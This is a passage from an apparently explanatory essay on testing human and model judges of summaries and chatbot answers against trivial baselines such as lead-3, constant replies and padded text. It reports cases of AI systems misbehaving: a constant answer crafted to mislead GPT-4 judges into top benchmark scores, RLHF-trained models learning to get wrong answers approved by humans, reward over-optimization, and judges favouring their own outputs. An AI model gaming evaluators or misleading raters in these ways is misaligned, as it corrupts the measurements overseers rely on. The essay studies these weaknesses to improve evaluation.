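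Liu and colleagues also left out a lead baseline. Each rater ranked six summaries, one reference and five written by models. Raters preferred the references, so they probably weren't just rewarding fluent machine-written text, but this doesn't show how they would have ranked copied sentences. The opening of a novel would almost certainly make a poor synopsis. The result is harder to guess on the dataset that combines several news articles about one event, where DUC systems struggled to beat the collected first sentences.

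### Scoring each quality separately

Separate scores can show where a baseline's advantage lies, as they did for the constant reply in the dialogue challenge. In *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019), people rated summaries of 100 news articles for readability and relevance. The lead baseline scored high on readability because journalists had written its sentences, but it scored lower on relevance than the researchers' models, by about one point on XSum. The reference summaries scored highest on both criteria.

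These raters evidently noticed when well-written sentences left out the main point. If the company sees the same pattern and lead-3 still wins the overall vote, its raters are probably giving too much weight to readability. In SummEval, by contrast, lead-3 beat the references on all four criteria, which makes it more likely that the references were weak or that the simple method works well.

Separate scores also help explain results for recent models. The references in Liu and colleagues' study led the models by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. Raters who cared mostly about smooth prose could have reversed the overall ranking by placing these two models above the references.

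The scores are only useful if raters can judge each quality separately. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues found that their raters could not distinguish coherence and relevance from their overall preference. A rater who likes a summary may give it high marks for everything, including qualities that played no part in the choice.

Raters agree more when the question is narrower. When Zhang and colleagues asked which of two summaries contained more facts, agreement rose to 0.32. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* describes an even narrower method, in which the researchers split a reference into single facts and raters mark whether a summary contains each one, and agreement reached 0.75. But raters check only for facts in the reference, so this method can't show whether the reference includes the right ones.

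Another option is the question-answering test from *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, with questions drawn from the source document instead of the reference summaries. Participants answer questions rather than state a preference, so a pleasant style can't directly raise the score.

### Ratings without the source

A rater who can't see the source can judge how a summary reads but not whether it is accurate or covers the main points. If hiding the source barely changes the results, accuracy and coverage may have had little influence on the original ratings.

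For *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, crowd workers scored summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5, once with the article and once without. Across 12 systems, the average scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93. Both sets of scores also rose with length, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.83. In a second round, the researchers compared four models and the references:

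| Summary | Score without the article | Score with the article | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 70 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 70 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 66 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 62 |
| References | 2.85 | 2.94 | 55 |

The order is the same in both columns, so people could have produced this ranking without reading the articles. The references came last both times. Raters without the article could not have checked for missing points or unsupported facts, the faults that Stiennon and colleagues found, so those faults can't be the only reason for the references' low scores. These raters may have disliked the references' disjointed style or shorter length.

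The researchers also looked at four raters who had each scored about 20 articles. Raters' scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.19 with the average score other raters gave with the article. So personal taste predicted a rating better than other people's judgments of the same evidence did. The raters even agreed with each other less with the article (0.22) than without it (0.35).

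These figures don't prove that raters ignored the articles. The 12 systems had all trained on the same kind of news summaries, and if they were about equally accurate, careful reading would have changed few scores. The correlation with length may also partly reflect better coverage by longer summaries.

Hiding the source from raters can greatly affect their rankings when errors are easy to spot. Sheff2, the restaurant system, ranked first only when raters couldn't see the facts. Raters can check a description against eight facts in seconds, but checking a summary against a news article can take minutes.

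The company could easily run this test on lead-3, although *Revisiting the Gold Standard* included no lead baseline among its systems. Suppose lead-3 wins 66% of comparisons when raters have the email and 65% when they don't. Its advantage must then come from something visible in the summaries themselves, such as their length or the customer's own lively wording. If it wins only 45% without the email, the raters were using the email in some way.

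Raters may have used the email to check facts or to find copied sentences, since nobody can recognize copying without seeing the source. To find out which, the company could have someone reword lead-3's summaries without changing their meaning. If the reworded version does just as well when raters have the email, copying was not the reason lead-3 won. If it does much worse, raters were probably rewarding the copied wording, provided the new version is accurate and reads equally well.

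### Where to start

The order in which raters rank the system, the references and the baseline suggests which test to run first. Here and in the table, ">" means "beats". Raters ranked baseline > system > references for both of the main 2019 models and for T5 on news in 2020. For the 2020 human-feedback model on news, they ranked baseline > references > system.

| Result | Likely causes | Next test | Remedy |
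|---|---|---|---|
| System > references > baseline | The system does the task well, or raters favor a feature that this baseline lacks | Try a baseline for another shortcut, such as padding | If that baseline loses too, report the win along with both baselines |
| System > baseline > references | The references are poor, or the system and baseline share a feature that raters like | Audit the references | Commission new references and use the baseline as the main opponent until they are ready |
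| Baseline > system > references | Raters took a shortcut, the references are poor, or the baseline is a good solution | Have experts judge a random sample, then read the raters' reasons | Retrain the raters, replace the references or choose a harder task, depending on the cause |
| Baseline > references > system | The baseline is a good solution, or raters favor its length or copied text | Repeat the test at equal length and without the source | Use the baseline if it is good enough, or correct the instructions |
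| References > system > baseline | The system has learned part of the task | Score each quality separately | Improve the system where it trails the references |
| References > baseline > system | The system makes errors that the baseline avoids | Audit the system's accuracy | Fix the system or use the baseline |
| All three are about equal | Raters are guessing, their tastes cancel out, or the test is too small | Add answers to a different request and compare individual raters | Replace careless raters, report the groups separately or collect more votes |
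| Each beats one and loses to one | Different qualities decide different pairs | Score each quality separately | Decide which quality matters most and ask about it directly |

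## What beating the baselines does not establish

Beating a trivial baseline rules out only the shortcut that the baseline exploits, although a single loss to one can undermine a claim. Model A might beat the staff's summaries, lead-3 and a padded answer just by sounding more confident than any of them.

A baseline can also lose even when raters reward the feature it relies on. A rater who likes a confident tone will still reject a confident answer to the wrong question, but may choose based on tone when both answers are relevant and fluent.

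### Shortcuts that a baseline cannot see

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) makes this argument about tests of natural language inference. In these tests, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a dataset for shortcuts, researchers train a model that sees only the hypothesis. If that model does badly, they often conclude that the dataset is sound.

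Feng and colleagues built a dataset that defeats a hypothesis-only baseline but takes no understanding to solve. They made three copies of each example in SNLI, a standard collection of premise-hypothesis sentence pairs, and gave each copy a different label. They then replaced each copy's premise with its label. A model given only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't be right more than a third of the time. A model that is also given the premise can score 100% by copying the label.

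A baseline that sees only the premise would catch this trick, so they built a second dataset that hides the label in both sentences. Each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis another, and the pair determines the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
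| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so one code word alone is useless, but both together give the answer away.

The original SNLI data contain a milder version of the problem. A model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" led the model to correctly choose contradiction, presumably because people usually smile at cameras. The hypothesis-only baseline could not have revealed this pattern because its input did not include the word "camera".

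Preference evaluations can have shortcuts of this kind too. Raters might favor answers that side with the person who wrote the request. A constant baseline's answer can't vary with that person's opinion, so it would lose even if siding with the writer decided every close vote.

Nobody can test every possible shortcut. As Feng and colleagues point out, anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. They also describe SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose creators chose wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers mistook for correct ones. BERT, a much stronger model, still solved it easily. Similarly, if a developer keeps revising a system until it beats lead-3, that win is weak evidence of quality.

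*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues for the point that a baseline's success shows that a cue exists in the data, not that a model uses it. To test whether the model does, the researchers edit only that cue, so any change in the model's answer must come from it. The same method works with human raters. A controlled variant is a copy of a system's answer with one feature changed, like the padded and reformatted answers described earlier. Because it is as relevant and fluent as the original, it can expose a preference that a cruder baseline would miss.

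### Confident wording

Raters can pass a test with a trivial baseline and still misjudge accuracy. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score, and another marked ten kinds of error. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different request, which got the lower rating more than 97% of the time. By the earlier calculation, fewer than about 6% of these ratings were guesses.

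Although these raters were attentive, they gave little weight to factual errors. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score far more than a false statement did.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error. The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without the instructions, but the researchers found that the cautious answers contained fewer.

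Overall scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because good answers may sound more confident. The instructions also changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and although the main comparison excluded refusals, the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is therefore better evidence than the correlation, even though the researchers knew what they were testing.

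For a cleaner test, the company could edit a finished answer, changing A's sentence "The customer seems to want a refund" to "The customer wants a refund." It should make this change only where the email settles the matter, since the edit could otherwise make a true statement false. It should also check that people notice the difference. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which participants see, in random order, two texts with the same underlying claim and mark on a five-point scale which one states it more confidently. If raters then prefer the assertive summary in 65% of comparisons, a system could get a win rate that high from tone alone.

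### Raters do not reward every surface feature

Rewriting an answer to change one feature can easily change others, especially if a language model does the rewriting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so both had been through the same process.

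Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Excluding ties and split votes, the majority chose the padded version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. The flattering version won about half the time. So raters can resist padding when they see two answers with nearly the same content, even though longer answers often win when the content also differs.

The jargon result also shows that ordinary votes can be misleading. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The jargon probably came with something they wanted, such as detail or expertise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the jargon and tried to keep everything else constant, most people disliked the jargon.

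The flattery result may understate the problem, because the researchers generated the opinions in the requests. People may react differently when an answer flatters them personally. To test this, a researcher could ask raters to write down an opinion of their own, then show them two answers that differ only in whether they praise it.

### Citations that do not support the answer

A web-search version of Arena lets people compare models that look up information and cite their sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on 13 such models, using the same kind of regression as Arena's style control. Answers with more citations tended to win.

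For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, an answer with a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale has a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. The number of citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

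Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. A model that consults more pages may write a better answer and also cite more. Some "irrelevant" citations were to pages on a related subject, which a user could still find helpful.

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect, because the researchers could add citations without rewriting the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI-generated answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The questions included how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Adding reference links increased trust in the answers, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or made up.

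In the other experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust, but five increased it no more than one did. Random citations taken from other participants' questions also increased trust, though less than valid ones did.

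The two experiments gave different results on whether citation quality matters, perhaps because a link from someone else's question is easier to recognize as wrong than a made-up link on the right subject. Ding's participants had to move the mouse over a citation to see its address. They did so for only 9.8% of the answers with citations, but 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, which may be enough to explain the lower trust.

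Both experiments measured trust in a single answer, so they don't measure how often an irrelevant citation would change a vote between two answers. A preference evaluation could measure this by including three copies of the same answer: one without citations, one with its own, and one with citations borrowed from an answer to a different request. If raters prefer the copy with borrowed citations to the one without any, the mere presence of citations wins votes. Directly comparing the copy with its own citations to the one with borrowed citations shows how much raters care whether citations support the answer.

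### Approval of wrong answers

Readers can see confident wording and citations in the text, but a wrong answer may look just like a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human-feedback training makes errors harder for people to detect. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten programming students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

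Training made judges more likely to accept the model's outputs as correct but hardly made the outputs more accurate. The acceptance rate for wrong outputs rose by roughly 20 percentage points. The judges weren't careless, since they used the full three minutes for answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. An attention check with an irrelevant answer would not have revealed the problem, because the judges would almost certainly have rejected that answer.

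However, the experiment may exaggerate how much ordinary training contributes. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model for the reading questions never saw the passage. The model in training saw such a short piece of it that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer, so it could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model picked the same one of the two options about 98% of the time, and the constant baseline "always A" would have been about as accurate.

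When Chandna and colleagues used the full passages and a newer model, and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judgments. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that people can approve wrong answers than that standard training causes them to.

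The company can test its raters by planting an error. It copies one of A's summaries, changes the customer's deadline from Tuesday to Thursday, and has raters compare the two versions with the email in front of them. The correct version should win nearly every time. The company can then repeat the test with an assertive wrong version and a cautious correct one. If the correct version's win rate falls from 90% to 65%, the difference in tone has shifted a quarter of the votes to the wrong version. A planted error is probably easier to find than a model's subtle misreading, so raters who do well on this test may still miss real errors.

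### Are preferences the goal?

One could object that preference evaluations are supposed to measure what people like, so raters can't be wrong to reward a feature they like. Someone who enjoys a confident answer with many links is getting what they want.

Miroyan and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view. They treat the winning answer as the one that suits the user rather than the correct one, since only the user knows what they wanted. Three experts who judged 100 of the conversations agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in taste. The results on padding and jargon also support the objection, because raters mostly rejected both when the answers differed in little else.

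People can prefer something because they are mistaken about it. A user who likes citations may assume that the sources support the answer. If they don't, the vote reflects a false belief, and the user might choose differently after opening the links.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much it can matter whether people learn the correct answers. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. When participants never learned the correct answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the rates were 21% and 67%.

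Raters in a preference evaluation usually get no such feedback, so they resemble the first group. However, the experiments measured persuasion, and a person might enjoy talking to an adviser without believing it. The citation experiment by Ding and colleagues provides weaker evidence. When participants had checked an answer's random citations, they gave it an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. Participants checked only 193 answers in all, and those who checked may already have been suspicious.

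The objection is therefore stronger for a friendly tone than for a false impression of accuracy. To separate the two, the company could tell raters after the vote what differed between the answers and ask whether they would change their choice. Raters who still prefer an answer after learning that its links are irrelevant probably just like its appearance, but if most switch, the original vote was a mistake. Some people will switch because they think the researcher expects it, so the company should also reveal a harmless difference in some pairs and see how many switch.

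The company also has to decide what it wants to claim. It could truthfully say that its staff prefer A's summaries even if the staff missed errors, but the votes alone would not show that A's summaries are more accurate.

### Are trivial baselines still worth the money?

Another objection is that testing trivial rules wastes votes because current models are so much better. Lead-3 won in 2019 and 2020 against models that are very weak by today's standards. Even in 2023, answers to the wrong request lost almost every comparison in the study by Hosking and colleagues, and a fixed sentence would probably do no better against a current chatbot on most requests.

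A small test is enough to confirm a gap that large. If the system wins 29 of 30 comparisons against the baseline, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 83% to 99%. The company can then stop testing against the baseline and spend the rest of its budget on controlled variants, which stay useful as models improve.

There is less reason to drop lead-3 from tests of summarization. Its quality depends on how informative the opening of a news story or customer email is, and that doesn't change when models improve. The evidence that current models would beat it is also mostly indirect, since Liu and colleagues left it out of their 2026 comparison. If the company has to pay for every email A summarizes, it would want to know first whether raters prefer A's summaries to the email's first three sentences.

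## When a model replaces the rater

If the company wants to test a new prompt for model A every week, it can't hire raters each time. It will probably use a reward model or a judge model, which reads the email and both summaries and picks one. The case for a trivial baseline stays the same, because the judge's verdicts can't show that the judge rewards good summaries.

A judge model can explain every verdict, unlike most voters, but it still needs a baseline because it can give coherent reasons for verdicts that people reject. Mikhailov and colleagues also tested 12 judge models on their multilingual votes, and had people read some of the judges' explanations without seeing the answers. When a judge had disagreed with the human annotator, readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human verdict from only 2%.

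Testing baselines on a judge model is also cheap. The human annotators in that study earned $25 an hour and took about 12 minutes per comparison, which included writing reasons for five ratings, so each comparison cost about $5. At that price, comparing ten baselines with the references on 800 emails would cost $40,000. A judge model can make the same 8,000 comparisons for a small fraction of that.

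### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same irrelevant answer to every request in three benchmarks that use a version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare a model's answers with those of an earlier model, while MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Benchmark | Requests | Constant answer | Best verified model, September 2024 |
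|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers wrote the baseline text to mislead the judge about what it was comparing, so the result doesn't show that the judge prefers vague or evasive answers. They assumed, almost certainly correctly, that people would never choose such a text, but they didn't test this.

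The researchers also had ChatGPT write constant responses without this trick, which praised their own clarity or asked for a high rating. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Human raters in the dialogue challenge found "I don't know what you mean" more relevant than random comments, but an ordinary constant like this would probably do just as badly against GPT-4's answers.

The crafted constant therefore has different implications from lead-3's win in 2019. A summarizer can learn to copy without anyone intending it, but an honest developer's model is unlikely to produce text that misleads the judge as the constant does, so the constant gives little reason to doubt that model's win rate. It mainly shows that a high score is poor evidence when the developer has a reason to cheat, or when training has optimized for the judge's scores.

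Length control made the problem worse. It raised the constant's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, and an earlier version's from 59.5% to 76.8%. Both responses were short, and the adjustment compensated for that by estimating how they would do at the length of a real answer. That estimate has no useful meaning, because a longer version would still not answer the request.

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people. That would not have revealed the weakness, because agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how a judge will treat unusual ones. Zheng and colleagues also tested a judge based on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. It matched the majority of human votes 68.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single person, yet a constant response adapted to this judge had a length-controlled win rate of 95.1%.

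According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's official results file still lists the constant-response entry first, at 86.46%, but marks it as adversarial. The project's PyPI page, *alpaca eval*, warns more generally that automatic evaluators may favor style over factual accuracy.

Arena-Hard-Auto has changed more. Its second version has 500 new difficult requests and 250 creative writing requests, and it uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. New requests alone offer little protection, since the constant response worked without using any information about the old ones. New judges may help for a while. The version of the response that scored 76.8% with GPT-4 as judge scored only 0.4% with Llama 3 70B before the researchers adapted it. Two other defenses, rewording the judge's published instructions and filtering out improbable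 text, did not reliably stop the attack.

### Trivial texts and reward models

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their two reward models on invented texts other than lead-3 and the repeated title. In each test, they paired texts that should score higher with texts that should score lower, and counted how often each model ranked the pairs correctly.

| Text that should score higher | Text that should score lower | Smaller model correct | Larger model correct |
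|---|---|---|---|
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Lead-3 | Lead-3 with its sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Reference | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Reference | Lead-3 | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Post's title | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

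Both models easily spotted a title from the wrong post, so they were using the source. The results for lead-3 are harder to interpret, because some posts open with a better summary than the one their author wrote. The larger model's result for the repeated title is a clearer failure, because repeating a title adds no information.

The last row covers only posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller model still usually scored the summary higher with the question added. Many posts on other forums ask for advice, so the model may have learned that a good summary ends with such a question.

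The larger model predicted human votes better on ordinary Reddit summaries, but it did worse than the smaller one on three of these seven tests. Both models were trained on the 2020 votes, so the raters' habits alone can't explain why the repeated title misled one model and the added question misled the other. These failures depend at least partly on what each model learned.

The reward models also favored longer responses more than people did. In the editing experiment, the larger model preferred the longer improved versions about as often as people did, but it chose the shorter improved versions only 66% of the time, 10 percentage points less often than people.

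Such errors matter because training can exploit them. Stiennon and colleagues tuned several summarizers on an earlier reward model, optimizing some much harder than others for a high score. Raters liked the summaries better at first, but quality fell with further optimization, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Before training begins, a developer can run the reward model on a list of trivial texts. If a repeated title scores well, the tuned model may learn to repeat itself.

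Removing a preference for length can create a preference for shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The first two averaged about 170 and 180 words, and the padded version nearly 480. If length didn't matter, a model would rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with and without padding.

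An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, did no better than chance at the original lengths but usually ranked the padded correct solution above the wrong one. A test with only the padded solutions would have made it seem good at checking math. For several newer models, padding a correct solution made them more likely to prefer the shorter wrong one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, which overcorrected. The padding may have introduced mistakes in some solutions, which would justify part of the newer models' penalty for padding.

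Fein and colleagues also added a short expression of doubt before correct answers. This lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five tended to prefer a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. The crowd workers who missed more errors in assertive answers had a similar weakness.

### Length and informativeness in judge models

Judge models differ in how they treat padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave them 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. On a measure where 0 means no preference, three judges favored the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favored the shorter one, scoring −0.12. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a complete reply and the other was the same reply cut to about 40% of its length. These four judges picked the complete reply at least 88% of the time, so the three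 that favored padding could also recognize a more complete answer.

Not every automatic evaluator has this problem. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes a scoring system, built on a language model, that gave little or no credit for padding. Repeating the whole response lowered its score, and adding text raised it only if the text contained new information. Developers therefore need to test the evaluator they plan to use.

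In the data from Mikhailov and colleagues, model judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people favored the longer answer about equally when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favored the longer one by 9.1 percentage points more than people did.

Pairs that people called ties are especially useful because the human vote favors neither answer. When a judge picked a winner in such a pair, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Only one person labeled each pair, so some of the longer answers may have had a real advantage that the annotator missed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap from 50%.

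The same study included a trivial rule that always predicts the most common human verdict for the language and criterion, which is usually a tie for safety and truthfulness. The rule was right 66.0% of the time, and only one of the 12 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, with 68.8%. The rule had an unfair advantage because it took the most common verdicts from the test data, and nine judges beat it on a measure that gives equal weight to wins for either side and ties. But without the rule, a reader might have taken 65% accuracy as evidence of careful judging.

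Some model judges barely use the evidence they are given. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that compare two answers to a question about an image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Another judge's agreement with people was a percentage point higher without the image. Hiding the news article from human raters had similarly little effect on their ranking of summaries.

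The judges seemed to choose the more informative answer, with more detail and explanation, even when the image contradicted it. To measure this, the researchers asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. People had preferred that answer in 68% of the pairs, so always choosing it would have matched their preferences more often than any of the six judges, the best of which reached 66.9%. This rule ignores the image, but it isn't a trivial baseline because applying it takes a language model.

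The researchers tested four of the judges both with and without equalizing the lengths of the answers. When people preferred the less informative answer, these judges' accuracy fell by 41 to 60 percentage points without equalized lengths and by 34 to 45 points with them, so controlling for length removed only part of the drop. The judges could often answer the question correctly when asked directly, which suggests that they had the ability but didn't use it when comparing answers.

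These gaps don't show that people are free of the same bias, because Zou and colleagues count the human choice as correct in every pair, so people score 100% by definition. A second group of people might also agree with the first less often when the first group had preferred the less informative answer.

### What the judge's verdict implies about people

If a judge model prefers lead-3 to the staff's summaries in 66% of comparisons, the company has reason to doubt the judge's result that A beats those summaries, even if people would also prefer lead-3. The company still has to find out why lead-3 won, as it would with human raters.

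But it can't conclude that its human raters would prefer lead-3 too. A model judge can also favor its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. If the company uses the same model to write and judge summaries, this preference could help A beat lead-3 even if A's summaries are no more useful to the staff.

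Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers received high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. The attention check by Hosking and colleagues showed that attentive people rarely make that mistake.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The five best judges in the multilingual study agreed more with each other than with people, and in 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict and it differed from the human one. Their majority vote was no more accurate than the best single judge.

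A baseline's loss under a model judge is equally weak evidence of how people would rate it. A judge that penalizes length will reject a padded answer that a hurried rater might choose. A reward model trained on the votes of the company's own raters provides better evidence, but the two models from 2020 show that models trained on the same votes can make different errors.

The company can use a judge to choose which baselines to test on people. For example, it could have the judge compare 50 fixed sentences, several versions of lead-k and some padded summaries with the references on 200 emails, then pay raters to vote on the few that did best. The raters should see fresh emails. They should also see one or two baselines that scored poorly with the judge but exploit a shortcut people are likely to take, since the judge's results can reveal only shortcuts that affect its own votes. If lead-3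 wins 66% of comparisons with the judge but only 40% with people on the same emails, the company should stop using that judge to compare summaries.
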